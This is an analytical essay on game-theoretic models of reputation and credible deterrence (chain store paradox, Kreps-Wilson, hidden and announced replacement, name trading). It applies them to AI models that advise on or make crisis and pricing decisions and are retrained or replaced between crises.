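# Reputation and credible resolve when the decision-maker is a frequently updated AI model

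## What a reputation for resolve is, and what a model update changes

Deterrence means keeping another party from doing something by threatening to respond if it does. States use it to prevent invasion, and firms use it to keep rivals from entering their markets. Carrying out the threat usually hurts the threatener too, sometimes badly, so the other side has to judge whether the threatener would go through with it. It often judges partly by what the threatener did the last time somebody tested it.

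A record is useful only to the extent that the next decision-maker resembles the one that made it. Scholars have long argued about what happens to a country's record when its leader changes. AI models change much more often than leaders do. If a model makes the decision in a crisis, or shapes it by advising the people who do, its developer may retrain or replace the model before the next crisis, and the record may then describe a decision-maker that no longer exists.

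### Threats, resolve and reputation

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling separated deterrence from "compellence", his word for using a threat to make someone act. A driver can deter an oncoming car by parking across the road and staying there, which leaves the other driver to decide whether to collide. Making a parked car move is harder, because the threatening driver must drive so fast that only the other driver can still prevent the crash. Compellence also needs a deadline and some indication of how much the target must do, whereas a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. Reputation matters to both, but the standard theory models deterrence.

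Schelling illustrates what makes a threat work with a chemist from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who walks past the London police with explosive in his jacket and a detonator in his hand. The explosive gives him the means to carry out his threat, but he says the police leave him alone because they believe he would use it. Resolve is the willingness to suffer the consequences of carrying out a threat rather than give way. Credibility is the other side's estimate of the probability that the threatener will carry it out. The chemist has credibility, but nobody finds out whether he has resolve because nobody tries to arrest him.

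Reputation is what others believe about an actor's resolve, based on its past conduct. In *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a 2024 essay from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Yuji Maeda points out that an actor does not own its reputation. Others may be wrong about the actor, and they may keep their belief long after the events behind it have stopped being a good guide to its resolve.

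Schelling thought a reputation for resolve was "one of the few things worth fighting over", as quoted by NIDS, because the credibility of each of a country's commitments depends on how it handles the others. On this view, the United States had to react in Berlin because the Soviet Union would otherwise stop believing that it would react anywhere else. As an extreme example, he argued that no American government could let the Soviets have California and still persuade them that it would fight for Texas. So the value of fighting over a minor place may lie almost entirely in the later crises it prevents. Political scientists have since disputed whether governments judge one another's resolve from past behavior in this way.

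Deterrence also needs more than credibility. Lonergan (2025) lists the other requirements in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*: the threatener must communicate clearly, threaten something the adversary cares about, and reassure the adversary that it will escape punishment if it complies. An adversary who expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back.

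### One challenger, one defender

A small game models the problem. A challenger decides whether to stay out or challenge. If it challenges, the defender decides whether to yield or resist.

| What happens | Challenger gets | Defender gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenger stays out | 0 | 1 |
| Challenger challenges, defender yields | 1 | 0 |
| Challenger challenges, defender resists | −1 | −1 |

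The defender's credibility, *c*, is the probability that the challenger assigns to resistance. A challenge gives the challenger 1 with probability 1 − *c* and −1 with probability *c*, for an expected value of 1 − 2*c*. Staying out gives 0. The challenger therefore challenges when *c* is below one half and stays out when *c* is above one half.

The defender wants *c* to be high. But once challenged, it gets 0 from yielding and −1 from resisting, so a defender facing a single challenge prefers to yield. A challenger that knows these payoffs expects this and challenges. The defender can announce beforehand that it will resist, which doesn't lower its payoff unless someone tests it, but a challenger who works through the payoffs has no reason to believe the announcement.

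### The chain store paradox

If a defender expects twenty crises, it seems that resisting in the first few, despite the losses, could deter later challengers. The German economist Reinhard Selten studied this idea in 1978 with the example of a chain store that has branches in many towns and faces one potential competitor in each. He reasoned backwards from the last competitor.

In the twentieth crisis, the defender yields whatever it did before, because no later challenger is left to deter. The twentieth challenger knows this and challenges. Resisting in the nineteenth crisis would be worthwhile only if it could deter the twentieth challenger, and it can't, so the defender yields there too. The nineteenth challenger knows this and also challenges. The same reasoning applies to every earlier crisis, so every challenger challenges and the defender always yields. This result is called the chain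 store paradox because, although the reasoning is valid, almost anyone in the defender's place would at least try resisting early on, and most challengers would take notice.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982) observe in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that, under this argument, even a challenger that has watched the defender resist every time so far should expect it to yield next. They call past behaviour "utterly irrelevant" to the forecast. The argument does not apply to an endless series of crises, because there is no last crisis to start from. But an endless series permits many different outcomes, so assuming one does little to predict deterrence.

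### How a small doubt brings reputation back

The paradox arises because every challenger knows the defender's payoffs, knows that the others know them, and so has nothing to learn from the defender's record. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) instead assume that challengers see a small chance that the defender prefers resisting to yielding.

Game theorists call a player's private characteristics its type. A commitment type always carries out its threat, even when doing so lowers its payoff. An ordinary defender has the payoffs in the table above. Only an ordinary defender would ever yield, so yielding once reveals its type. Every later challenger then challenges, and Selten's argument applies to all the remaining crises. Resisting lowers the ordinary defender's payoff by 1 now, but it leaves later challengers unsure of the defender's type, which deters them.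 With enough crises ahead, the ordinary defender does best to behave as a commitment type would. Challengers foresee this and stay away, even if they are nearly sure that the defender is ordinary.

Let *n* be the number of crises left, counting the present one, and *p* the challenger's belief that it faces a commitment type. With these payoffs, an ordinary defender near the end of the series resists only some of the time, just often enough that resistance raises the next challenger's belief to 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. At that level, the next challenger is indifferent between challenging and staying out. By Bayes' rule, the belief after resistance equals *p* divided by the credibility *c*. Setting this equal to 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ gives *c* = 2ⁿ⁻¹ × *p*, with a ceiling of 1. The challenger stays out when *c* exceeds one half, or equivalently when *p* exceeds 1/2ⁿ. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the defender is a commitment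 type is therefore enough to keep challengers out while more than ten crises remain.

Kreps and Wilson trace the play for a doubt of one in ten. Filling in the credibility at each step gives this:

| Crises left | Belief in a commitment type | Credibility | Challenger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or more | 1/10 | 1 | stays out |
| 4 | 1/10 | 0.8 | stays out |
| 3 | 1/10 | 0.4 | challenges |
| 2, if the defender has just resisted | 1/4 | 0.5 | indifferent |
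| 1, if nobody challenged in the crisis before | 1/4 | 0.25 | challenges |

Kreps and Wilson actually set the defender's payoff slightly above 1 when the challenger stays out. Their strategies are still an equilibrium if the payoff is exactly 1, but the defender is indifferent at some points where it would otherwise have a clear preference.

Several assumptions matter more than that one. The result holds only if challengers never treat resistance as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson show that stranger beliefs can support other outcomes, but rule those beliefs out as implausible. The defender must also care about the future. With the payoffs used here, an ordinary defender that values each crisis at less than half the one before it yields at the first challenge. The challengers do not have to be different, since a single rival that returns repeatedly faces the same calculation. If the defender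 is also unsure about the challenger's type, both sides have a reputation to protect, and the game becomes a contest of endurance that lasts until a weak player gives in.

Milgrom and Roberts model the challengers' doubt differently. Their defender certainly loses by resisting in any single crisis, but challengers allow a small chance that it follows a simple rule, such as "always resist", without calculating. The results are much the same. They add that as this chance shrinks towards zero, resistance still deters with a probability well above zero, while the probability that anyone sees the defender resist shrinks to zero. When deterrence works, the crises that would have revealed a new decision-maker's type never happen, so there is very little conduct to judge it by.

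### What an update interrupts

In both models, the defender's type is set before the first crisis and stays the same through the last. Resisting in one crisis is evidence of how the defender will act in the next only because its type will be the same.

An update is any change to the deciding system between crises, and the successor is the model that decides afterwards. Updates come in several kinds:

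- **Retraining.** The developer trains the existing model further, which alters the numerical weights that determine its responses. The product may keep its name.
- **A new version.** The developer replaces the model with another from the same line, perhaps with a different design and different training data.
- **Changed instructions.** The weights stay as they were, but someone rewrites the standing text that tells the model what role it has, what to value and what it may do.
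- **A change of supplier.** The state or firm drops one developer's model and installs another's.

In the one-in-ten example, suppose the defender has just resisted with three crises left, and belief that it is a commitment type has risen to 1/4. The next challenger is indifferent between challenging and holding back. The model is then updated, and the challenger regards the successor as a fresh draw, with a one-in-ten chance of being a commitment type. If nobody expects a further update, credibility with two crises left is 0.2 and the challenger goes ahead. The defender has gained nothing from its earlier resistance, and would have had no reason to resist if it had foreseen the update.

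An update can also restore deterrence after a defender yields. Without an update, a defender that yielded with six crises left would be challenged in every remaining crisis. But if an update replaced it with a successor that challengers treated as a fresh draw, they would again see a one-in-ten chance that the defender was resolute. With five crises left, that is enough to deter the next challenger.

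Both calculations assume that an update erases the record, but it may not. Whether it does depends largely on the reputation holder, meaning whatever the other side attaches the record to. The holder could be the particular model version. It could also be the developer or its product line, if the other side reasons that a company that trains its models in similar ways will produce similar ones. Or it could be the owner, meaning the state, firm or person that the model acts for and that can change or override it.

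Retraining a model or replacing it with a new version ends the model version's record but may leave the developer's intact. A change of supplier ends both, and only the owner's record carries over. Changed instructions are harder to classify, because the model may now yield where it used to resist even though the weights, the developer and the owner stay the same.

Human cases already have this structure. NIDS suggests that the United States has a fairly strong reputation for resolve as a country and another that varies with the president, and that how the two interact is still unresolved. Schelling noticed that a government can change its credibility by changing who seems to be deciding. For example, sending a senior military officer to Berlin in a crisis hints that the decision now rests with someone bolder than the politicians. But he wanted American deterrence to rest on something sturdier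 than "guessing a president's temper". An owner who relies on an AI model faces the same choice between a threat that depends on the current model's disposition and one that would stay credible after the model is replaced.

AI makes it harder for an adversary to tell what kind of decision-maker it faces. Lonergan notes that even the engineers who build these models struggle to explain why a model produced a given output, and that companies keep many of the details secret. Private companies also do most of the development, and their interests may differ from those of the governments that use their products. In a crisis, part of the reputation for resolve may belong to the developer, even though it is not a party to the dispute.

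### What AI decides today

No government is known to have handed a decision about war to a language model. Militaries today mostly use AI for analysis and advice. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is focusing its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Nuclear uses are a lower priority, though work continues on areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. American early-warning systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, but human operators still interpret the data, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In the 2026 war against Iran, the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster.

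Scharre and Depp report that China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, a commitment Washington had already made for itself. These pledges are political statements, and formal arms control has been weakening. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, though it also sees modest progress on AI and nuclear risk outside the treaty system. Despite these pledges, Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders warned at a July meeting at the Vatican, covered in Diaz-Maurin's *AI for peace* (2026), that AI is rapidly eroding human control over decisions about nuclear use.

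The pledges and the warning are compatible, because a person can keep the final decision while a model selects the intelligence, estimates the other side's intentions and drafts the options. Agahi worries that an AI system's assessment could sway officials while leaving out political context or uncertainty that they needed to know about. If the model leans towards standing firm and its successor leans towards compromise, the same official may act differently in two similar crises. An adversary who knew only the official's record would miss the model's influence. How much this matters depends on how far officials defer to the model, which probably varies a good deal between offices.

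Commerce may provide a purer case sooner. The chain store game was about firms, and Milgrom and Roberts had real price wars in mind, including those in which shipping lines used "fighting ships" against new competitors in the early twentieth century. A company that let an AI agent set prices in response to new entrants would put the agent in the defender's position, with no pledge of human control to prevent it. Fully delegated military decisions are further off. Lonergan counts delegation to AI agents among the current or near-term possibilities, and thinks it could make a threat more credible but leave the adversary unsure whether anyone could still call off the response. Automated launch systems raised a similar worry long before language models. For now, the problem of the updated decision-maker is partly about advisers and commercial agents that exist, and partly about military systems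 that nobody is known to have built.

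## Formal models of reputation when the decision-maker can be replaced

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the defender faces a known number of crises and keeps the same type throughout. Later models relax both assumptions. A defender that never changes is easier to analyze, and that case shows how much a defender could lose from an update.

### What a lasting defender can count on

Suppose the series of crises in the deterrence game has no fixed end, and challengers initially believe there is a 5% chance that the defender is a commitment type. If the defender is actually ordinary but resists every challenge, it will face at most four, however long the series continues.

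The proof is a counting argument. A challenger goes ahead only if it puts the defender's credibility, *c*, at one half or less. If the defender resists, Bayes' rule divides the belief in a commitment type by *c*, so the belief at least doubles. Starting from 0.05, it rises to at least 0.1 after the first resisted challenge, then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. At 0.8, the chance of a commitment type alone makes resistance more likely than not, so nobody challenges again. For any starting belief μ, the number of challenges cannot exceed log(1/μ)/log 2, which is about 4.3 for μ = 0.05.

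This argument underlies a theorem that Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* for a long-lived player facing a series of short-lived ones. The long-lived player's Stackelberg payoff is what it would get if it could bind itself in advance. In the deterrence game this is 1, because a challenger who is sure of resistance stays out. If the short-lived players see any chance that the long-lived player is bound in this way, a patient enough long-lived player gets close to its Stackelberg payoff in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. If instead everyone knows the payoffs, there is no such guarantee, and a patient player can end up with anything above a rather low minimum, as Manea explains in *Reputation*.

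Suppose the defender values each crisis at a fraction δ of the one before. In the worst case, all four challenges come at the start, and constant resistance earns an average of 2δ⁴ − 1 per crisis. This average is 0.92 when δ is 0.99 and 0.63 when δ is 0.95. It falls to zero when δ is about 0.84, and a less patient defender has no assurance that resisting beats giving in.

The guarantee requires weaker assumptions than Kreps and Wilson's result, which had to rule out challengers who read resistance as a sign of weakness. It depends on only one of the challengers' beliefs, the probability they assign to the type that always resists. In their survey *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) point out that challengers may also believe in any number of "quite crazy types" without weakening the guarantee.

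Games in which one side moves first can be an exception. Mailath and Samuelson describe a customer who decides whether to buy, after which the firm decides whether to work hard. A customer who expects poor work doesn't buy, so nobody sees how the firm would have behaved, and the firm can be stuck with no sales even if customers think it might be committed to good work. In deterrence the challenger also moves first, but the missing evidence doesn't harm a lasting defender, because the defender's conduct goes unseen only when the challenger stays out, which is what the defender wants.

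### How a lasting reputation wears away

In the models so far, everyone can see whether the defender resisted. In practice they often can't, because retaliation may be covert and a government may make a concession in private. Game theorists call monitoring imperfect when others see only a signal of the defender's action that depends partly on chance.

Suppose that after each challenge the public sees a signal that is right two times in three. Mailath and Samuelson use relative entropy to measure how far a forecast is from the true frequencies. If the defender always resists and everyone can see it, a challenger who thought the odds were even has an error of about 0.69. With the noisy signal, the error is only about 0.06, because each signal is weak evidence. The expected total error over the whole series cannot exceed log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by the error per challenge gives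 the earlier limit of four challenges for visible resistance, and a limit of about 53 on average for the noisy signal. If the defender is patient enough, the later benefits of a reputation still outweigh the losses over that many challenges.

Keeping the reputation is harder. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) study a long-lived player whose conduct others see only through a noisy signal. They prove that the others eventually learn the player's type with probability one if the reputation is for conduct that an ordinary player would not choose in a single round. Their example is an abstract game, but in the later survey Mailath and Samuelson apply the same payoffs to a firm that chooses high or low effort and customers who each choose a customised or standard product. Customers want the customised product only if they expect high effort.

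The reasoning is simplest for this firm when behaviour depends only on customers' current belief. If the ordinary firm worked hard in every round, like a committed firm, customers could learn nothing about its type from the results. A bad result would then not hurt its reputation, so it would have no reason to work hard. It must therefore slack off at least sometimes. Slacking makes bad results slightly more frequent, and over enough rounds customers can infer the firm's type from the difference. When customers can observe effort directly, a single lapse reveals the firm's type immediately, and the fear of exposure can keep it working hard indefinitely.

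This is consistent with the 1989 theorem and its later extension to noisy signals, which concern the average payoff as seen from the first round. A very patient firm can collect nearly all the benefit before its reputation runs out.

The proof by Cripps and colleagues covers games in which both sides move at the same time, and it requires evidence to keep arriving. A defender who deters every challenger produces no evidence, so its reputation doesn't erode. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) extends the result to the chain store game by assuming that some news about the defender's type reaches the public after every crisis, whether or not anyone challenged. For an AI model, published test results or leaked instructions could be such news.

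Without the news, a long enough series of crises deters early challengers, however small their belief in a commitment type. Dilmé and Kolb find that with the news, this full deterrence holds only if the defender's loss from resisting is no greater than a certain threshold. The threshold stays finite even as the defender comes to value all crises equally, because the news keeps lowering an ordinary defender's reputation and it can never count on keeping for long what it built by resisting. With the payoffs of 1 and −1 used here, a very patient defender still achieves full deterrence if the news takes at least two crises, on average, to halve the odds challengers give that an ordinary defender is committed.

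Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputation needs some way for uncertainty about types to be "continually replenished", and they had in mind a decision-maker whose type can change. Reputation can also last if some information is kept from the public. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Mehmet Ekmekci in which a ratings agency sees all the signals but publishes only a current rating, so customers never learn enough to identify the firm's type.

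### Replacement that nobody sees

In the standard models of this kind, there is a fixed probability after each round that a new player with a newly drawn type replaces the long-lived player. The players on the other side don't see the replacement happen, and Mailath and Samuelson call this "a critical assumption" in every such model they review.

A little turnover can help a reputation. Mailath and Samuelson restate a model they published in 2001, in which a firm is either competent or inept and an inept firm never makes an effort. They consider only behaviour that depends on the customers' current belief. If the firm is never replaced, customers can become so sure of its competence that a bad result hardly changes their belief, and the competent firm then has no reason to make an effort. Working backwards from that point, they show for a simple version of the model that the firm makes no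 effort at any stage. If customers always suspect that an inept firm may have taken over, good results continue to affect their belief. There is then an equilibrium in which the competent firm always makes an effort, as long as effort costs little enough. By the same logic, a defender has a continuing reason to live up to its record if others can never be entirely sure that it will.

*Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (Phelan, 2001) uses hidden replacement to explain why governments in poorer countries betray public trust erratically and win it back only slowly. Mailath and Samuelson adapt this model to a firm and its customers, with effort now visible. The ordinary firm randomizes its effort so that customers expect high and low effort with equal probability, until the probability they assign to the firm being committed to high effort passes one half. Low effort reveals that the firm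 is ordinary, and customers can then believe it might be committed only because it may have been replaced since. Each round of high effort after that nearly doubles the probability they assign to a committed firm.

If a firm has a 10% chance of being replaced each round and a new firm has a 5% chance of being committed, customers' belief that the firm is committed starts at 0.005 after a lapse. It then rises through 0.014, 0.03, 0.06, 0.11, 0.21 and 0.38 to 0.68, so it takes seven good rounds in a row to pass one half. Customers consider a firm with six good rounds exactly as likely to lapse as one that has just started.

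In the deterrence game, let the replacement rate, *r*, be the probability that the deciding model has been updated since the last crisis. Suppose challengers put the probability that the defender in the last crisis was committed at 0.9, and the probability that a new defender would be committed at 0.05. If they cannot see whether the defender was replaced, their belief that they face a committed defender in the next crisis is 0.9(1 − *r*) + 0.05*r*. Deterrence survives as long as this belief stays above one half, which requires *r* to be below about 0.47. This calculation assumes that an ordinary defender always yields. If it sometimes resists to protect its reputation, deterrence can survive a somewhat higher replacement rate.

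The calculation showing that a reputation can withstand nearly even odds of replacement covers only one step, so it is less reassuring than it looks. When deterrence works, nobody sees the defender resist, so nothing raises the belief that it is committed. At a replacement rate of only 0.1, seven crises without a challenge lower that belief from 0.9 to below one half. Then somebody challenges, and a committed defender has to prove itself again.

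In *Reputation and Impermanent Types*, Wiseman (2006) studies a chain store game in which the defender's type switches at random between tough and weak. Over a long series, periods of deterrence alternate with periods in which rivals enter. If the series is endless, there is also an equilibrium in which the defender gets less than its Stackelberg payoff, however patient it is, in contrast to the 1989 theorem for a defender that never changes.

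Wiseman also finds a minimum persistence below which a defender can't sustain any reputation for toughness. The deterrence game has an equivalent threshold when the series has a known end. Even if challengers were certain that the previous defender was committed, they would put the probability that the defender in the next crisis is committed at only 1 − 0.95*r*. When *r* exceeds about 0.53, this is below one half, so the final challenger always goes ahead, whatever the record, and by Selten's backward reasoning deterrence fails in every earlier crisis too.

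Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, are more hopeful about cases where replacement is rare. They calculate minimum payoffs for the long-lived player at the start and after any later history, including one in which it has damaged its reputation. Both minimums approach the Stackelberg payoff as the player becomes more patient and replacement becomes rarer, provided the two change at suitable rates.

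A variant of the counting argument shows why. If a line of defenders resists in all *t* crises, challengers must have given that unbroken record a probability of at least 0.05 × (1 − *r*)ᵗ, the probability that the first defender was committed and never replaced. But each challenger who went ahead put the probability of resistance at one half or less, so a record containing *k* resisted challenges has a probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. Both bounds can hold only if *k* is at most 4.3 + *t* × log₂(1/(1 − *r*)).

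The first term is the defender's loss from building a reputation, and the second is its loss from maintaining it. If the defender has just yielded, challengers' belief is 0.05*r* instead of 0.05, so the first term is larger.

| Replacement rate per crisis | Challenges to rebuild after yielding, at most | Added challenges per 100 crises, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 15 |
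| 0.3 | 6.1 | 51 |

Rare replacement makes a reputation easy to maintain but slow to rebuild, because once challengers have seen the defender yield, they doubt that anything has changed since. A very patient defender can tolerate the slow rebuilding, so it benefits from rare replacement. At replacement rates above about 0.29, challengers might appear in more than half of all crises, and the bound no longer guarantees that constant resistance is worthwhile.

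### Updates that everyone can see

These models fit a firm that quietly changes hands better than they fit an AI model, because a developer may announce an update and may release several before the next crisis. Ekmekci and colleagues note that their conditions hold when the players meet very often, since replacement between meetings is then rare. International crises are much less frequent. If a serious one comes every few years and the state installs a new model every few months, the probability of replacement between crises is practically 1. A pricing agent that faces new competitors every week comes closer to meeting these conditions.

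When everybody knows that the model has changed, its reputation depends on inheritance, *h*, the probability that a successor keeps its predecessor's disposition to resist. Suppose again that challengers think the old model is committed with probability 0.9, and that a successor which doesn't inherit the disposition is committed with probability 0.05. After the change is announced, they think the successor is committed with probability 0.9*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*). This stays above one half only if *h* is greater than about 0.53.

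This condition is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 0.47, because an unseen replacement with no inheritance and a public one with partial inheritance both mix the old belief with a fresh draw and differ only in the proportions. When updates are hidden and successors sometimes inherit, deterrence survives the step if *r* × (1 − *h*) is below 0.47.

The inheritance required of each version rises with the number of updates between crises. If four successive versions each had to pass on the disposition, each would need an inheritance of about 0.85 for deterrence to survive. With ten versions, each would need about 0.94. The starting beliefs of 0.9 and 0.05 are illustrative, but the compounding would occur with other numbers too.

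In the worst case, a new version inherits none of its predecessor's reputation, and each announced update resets challengers' belief to 0.05. A defender that always resists then faces at most four challenges between updates. If there are *N* crises between updates, it loses at most 4 and gains at least *N* − 4, for a total of at least *N* − 8. A defender that always yields and always faces challenges gets 0. Resisting is therefore guaranteed to do better than yielding only if more than eight crises separate updates.

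Reputation could well be valuable with fewer crises between updates than the guarantee suggests, because the guarantee covers every Nash equilibrium, including ones in which challengers persist as long as their beliefs allow. If everyone knows the date of the next update, each interval between updates is a small chain store game with a known end. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a belief of 0.05 deters challengers from the outset while five or more crises remain. With *N* crises between updates, an ordinary defender earns *N* − 4 per interval. For eight crises that is 4, compared with a worst-case guarantee of zero.

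When the update date is known, challengers start to come in the last four crises before it, because an ordinary model that is about to lose its record has little reason to protect it. An owner could avoid this by updating at unpredictable times. Suppose there is a fixed chance of an announced update after each crisis, and the owner cares equally about all crises. Constant resistance is then guaranteed to be worthwhile if updates are, on average, more than about 6.3 crises apart. This figure is lower than eight because some intervals end before all four challengers have come, while others continue long after the last one.

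Noise makes the problem much worse. If the public signal of a defender's conduct is right only two times in three, the defender may face up to 53 challenges on average before its reputation is secure, and the break-even interval grows from eight crises to about 106. No state has that many serious crises with one rival between software updates, so this guarantee would do little to protect a military model whose conduct outsiders could barely make out. It would need to inherit its predecessor's reputation, or rely on a reputation attached to something that outlasts the model.

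### Updates that the owner chooses

In all these calculations, updates arrive by chance or on a schedule, but owners also replace models because of what the models did. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study deliberate replacement, though their subject is electoral accountability. Good politicians always make an effort, while opportunists like holding office but dislike effort. Voters cannot observe effort directly, but they see how an incumbent has performed and decide whether to keep the incumbent or draw a new politician from a pool.

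If effort is only a small burden, performance reflects it closely and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work. But there are also equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking, however long the game goes on. In these equilibria, voters sometimes dismiss an incumbent who is more likely than average to be good, because they expect that an opportunist with such a good record would now shirk. If conditions are too unfavourable for any equilibrium to keep opportunists working all the time, the long-run result is better. In every equilibrium, voters eventually remove every opportunist and find a good politician, whom they keep permanently.

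An owner who wanted a resolute model could try the same method, keeping a model that resisted and replacing one that yielded. If a model has no interest in staying in service, as may be true of many, the threat of replacement gives it no incentive and the method works only by selection. If one model in twenty is resolute and all the others yield, the owner will lose nineteen crises on average before finding a resolute one. Once challengers know the owner has found one, they stop testing it, which is the purpose. But unless inheritance is high, updating the model for better security or greater ability would put the reputation at risk again, so the owner has to leave it alone.

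Deterrence is harder than the electoral case for two reasons. First, voters see some performance every period, whereas the owner learns about a model's resolve only when somebody challenges it. Second, in the model of Kartik and colleagues, the voters who replace the politician also need to judge the next one, whereas a challenger has to judge the successor without knowing why the owner made the change. If an owner withdraws a model soon after it resisted with heavy losses, a challenger might reasonably suspect that the owner wanted a softer model, and expect less resolve from the successor than from a random draw. Withdrawing a model that had yielded would suggest the reverse. The calculations above ignore such inferences because they treat every successor that inherits nothing as a fresh draw at 0.05.

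### When challengers misjudge what commitment looks like

Every result so far assumes that the other side knows what a committed player would look like from outside. In *The fragility of reputation effects*, Vong (2026) drops that assumption and finds that a very small error can destroy the benefit of a reputation, even when the player is never replaced.

Vong uses the firm and its customers again, with a noisy signal of effort. Suppose high effort produces a good result 80 per cent of the time and low effort 40 per cent. A firm that could bind itself to high effort would earn 2 per round, while a firm that everyone knows to be ordinary can earn at most 1.5. By the standard theory, a patient ordinary firm earns nearly 2 if customers see even a small chance that it is committed to high effort. Now suppose customers wrongly think that a committed firm would produce good results 81 per cent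 of the time. Vong proves that a patient ordinary firm then earns no more than 1.5 in any equilibrium, the same limit as if customers knew it was ordinary.

Suppose customers expect a committed firm to produce good results 81 per cent of the time. No firm can do this, and an ordinary firm that always works hard produces good results 80 per cent of the time. Customers who compare explanations find that this record fits an ordinary firm that happens to be working hard better than it fits a committed firm. A longer record gives them stronger evidence for the wrong conclusion about what such a firm is worth. Vong shows that the reputation effect disappears exactly when no mixture of the firm's possible actions could produce the signals that customers expect from a committed type.

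A reputation effect survives in altered form if an ordinary firm could produce the results customers expect of a committed firm by working hard some of the time. Suppose the committed firm works hard 60 per cent of the time, which gives good results 64 per cent of the time, but customers expect good results 65 per cent of the time. An ordinary firm can match that expectation by working hard 62.5 per cent of the time, and it can build a reputation for doing so. Mixing doesn't always preserve reputation effects, however. In another of Vong's examples, some reports are inconclusive, and the firm can't affect how many. If customers think a committed firm would have slightly fewer of them, reputation effects vanish again.

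A rival might make this sort of error about an AI model by believing that a truly committed machine would respond faster, or send fewer ambiguous messages, than any real system does. Every ordinary delay would then slightly weaken the rival's belief that the model is committed. A long record would not protect the model, because each new observation would add to the mistaken case against it.

Two things limit how far this applies to deterrence. Vong assumes that monitoring is imperfect. If everyone can see whether the defender resisted, a committed type always resists and an ordinary one can do the same, so the standard is attainable. The result also concerns the limit of extreme patience, and small errors damage a reputation slowly. With the figures of 80 and 81 per cent, and customers who expect even an ordinary firm to work hard, it takes more than 2,000 observations on average to halve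 the odds that the firm is committed. No model would face that many crises before its next update. If customers expected 95 per cent instead of 81, about five observations would be enough.

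## Reputation held by the owner's name instead of the model

An update may wipe out a model's record, but the state or firm behind the model keeps its name. Customers of an old company rarely know who runs it, but they rely on its name anyway. Economists have worked out when that is reasonable, and much depends on who profits from the name after the people acting under it have left.

### Why a short-lived seller would protect a name

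In Japan in 1984, David Kreps, who helped develop the 1982 reputation model, presented a theory of corporate culture, which he published in English in 1990. Itoh (2016) explains in *A Retrospective* that the firm in this theory is only an intangible name. A series of short-lived employers make decisions under that name, and people can rely on it only if each employer has a stake in keeping its reputation good.

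The 2016 study notes *Kreps (1990)* present this as a game between a customer and a seller. If the customer doesn't trust the seller, both get 0. If the customer trusts the seller and the seller is honest, both get 1. A seller who abuses the trust gets 2 and leaves the customer with −1. A seller who will meet only one customer therefore cheats, and the customer, foreseeing this, stays away. A seller with an endless series of customers does better to be honest, as long as it values each round at least half as much as the one before.

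Now suppose each seller serves for a single round. It buys a name at the start for a price *p* and can resell it at the end for the same price, but nobody will buy the name if the seller has cheated. An honest seller earns −*p* + 1 + *p*, or 1, while a cheating seller earns 2 − *p*. If *p* is greater than 1, even a seller that will be gone by the next round stays honest.

The arrangement works only if each owner expects to find a next buyer for the name. If everyone knows which round is the last, the name loses its value in every round, by the same backward induction as in the chain store paradox. The name also has value only because customers expect it to matter. In another equilibrium, customers ignore names and nobody pays for one.

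Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models a market in which some sellers are better than others and customers can't see when a name changes hands. In this market, names have value and are traded even if the game has a known end. But no equilibrium exists in which only good sellers buy good names, because customers would then take a good name as proof of quality, and bad sellers would want to buy it too.

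An announced model update is more like a sale that customers can see. A name can survive that too, if customers have reason to think the name is worth most to a buyer who will live up to it. But the notes *Tadelis (2001)*, on a later paper, report that welfare can fall when clients observe the trade in names, presumably because a seller close to retirement works hard only for the resale price. Trade itself can also do harm. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, find that successful sellers recover the full value of their reputation when they sell, but earn smaller premiums for good work before then. If sellers discount the future, they are all worse off than if nobody could sell a trademark.

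### A model in its last round

Unlike Kreps's departing seller, who collects the resale price, a retired model receives nothing. If a model's objective counts only crises during its own service, and it predicts an update before the next one, it yields as a defender facing a single challenge would.

The owner of an AI model still gains from deterring later challengers, whichever model it is using by then. If one concession by any of its models would bring challenges forever, the owner prefers to resist as long as it values each crisis more than half as much as the one before. But the threat is credible only if the model gives future crises the same weight the owner does, including those that come after the model is replaced, and if the owner can find successors that will do the same.

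*Ownership, governance, and the brand-capital firm* (Noe, Rebello and Rietz, 2017) comes closest to this situation. In the paper, a firm's passive owner hires managers who have no reputation of their own. Managers can secretly use a cheaper production method and pocket the savings. Customers rate the firm's oversight system, meaning the culture, accounting and risk controls that are supposed to prevent this. They take a bad product as a sign of a flaw in the system and lower its rating. When the rating is already low, the owner adds deferred pay that the manager loses if quality disappoints.

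For an AI model, the equivalent of the oversight system is the owner's procedure for choosing, instructing and testing models. Deferred pay is unlikely to influence a model that has no use for money, so the owner has to rely almost entirely on this procedure.

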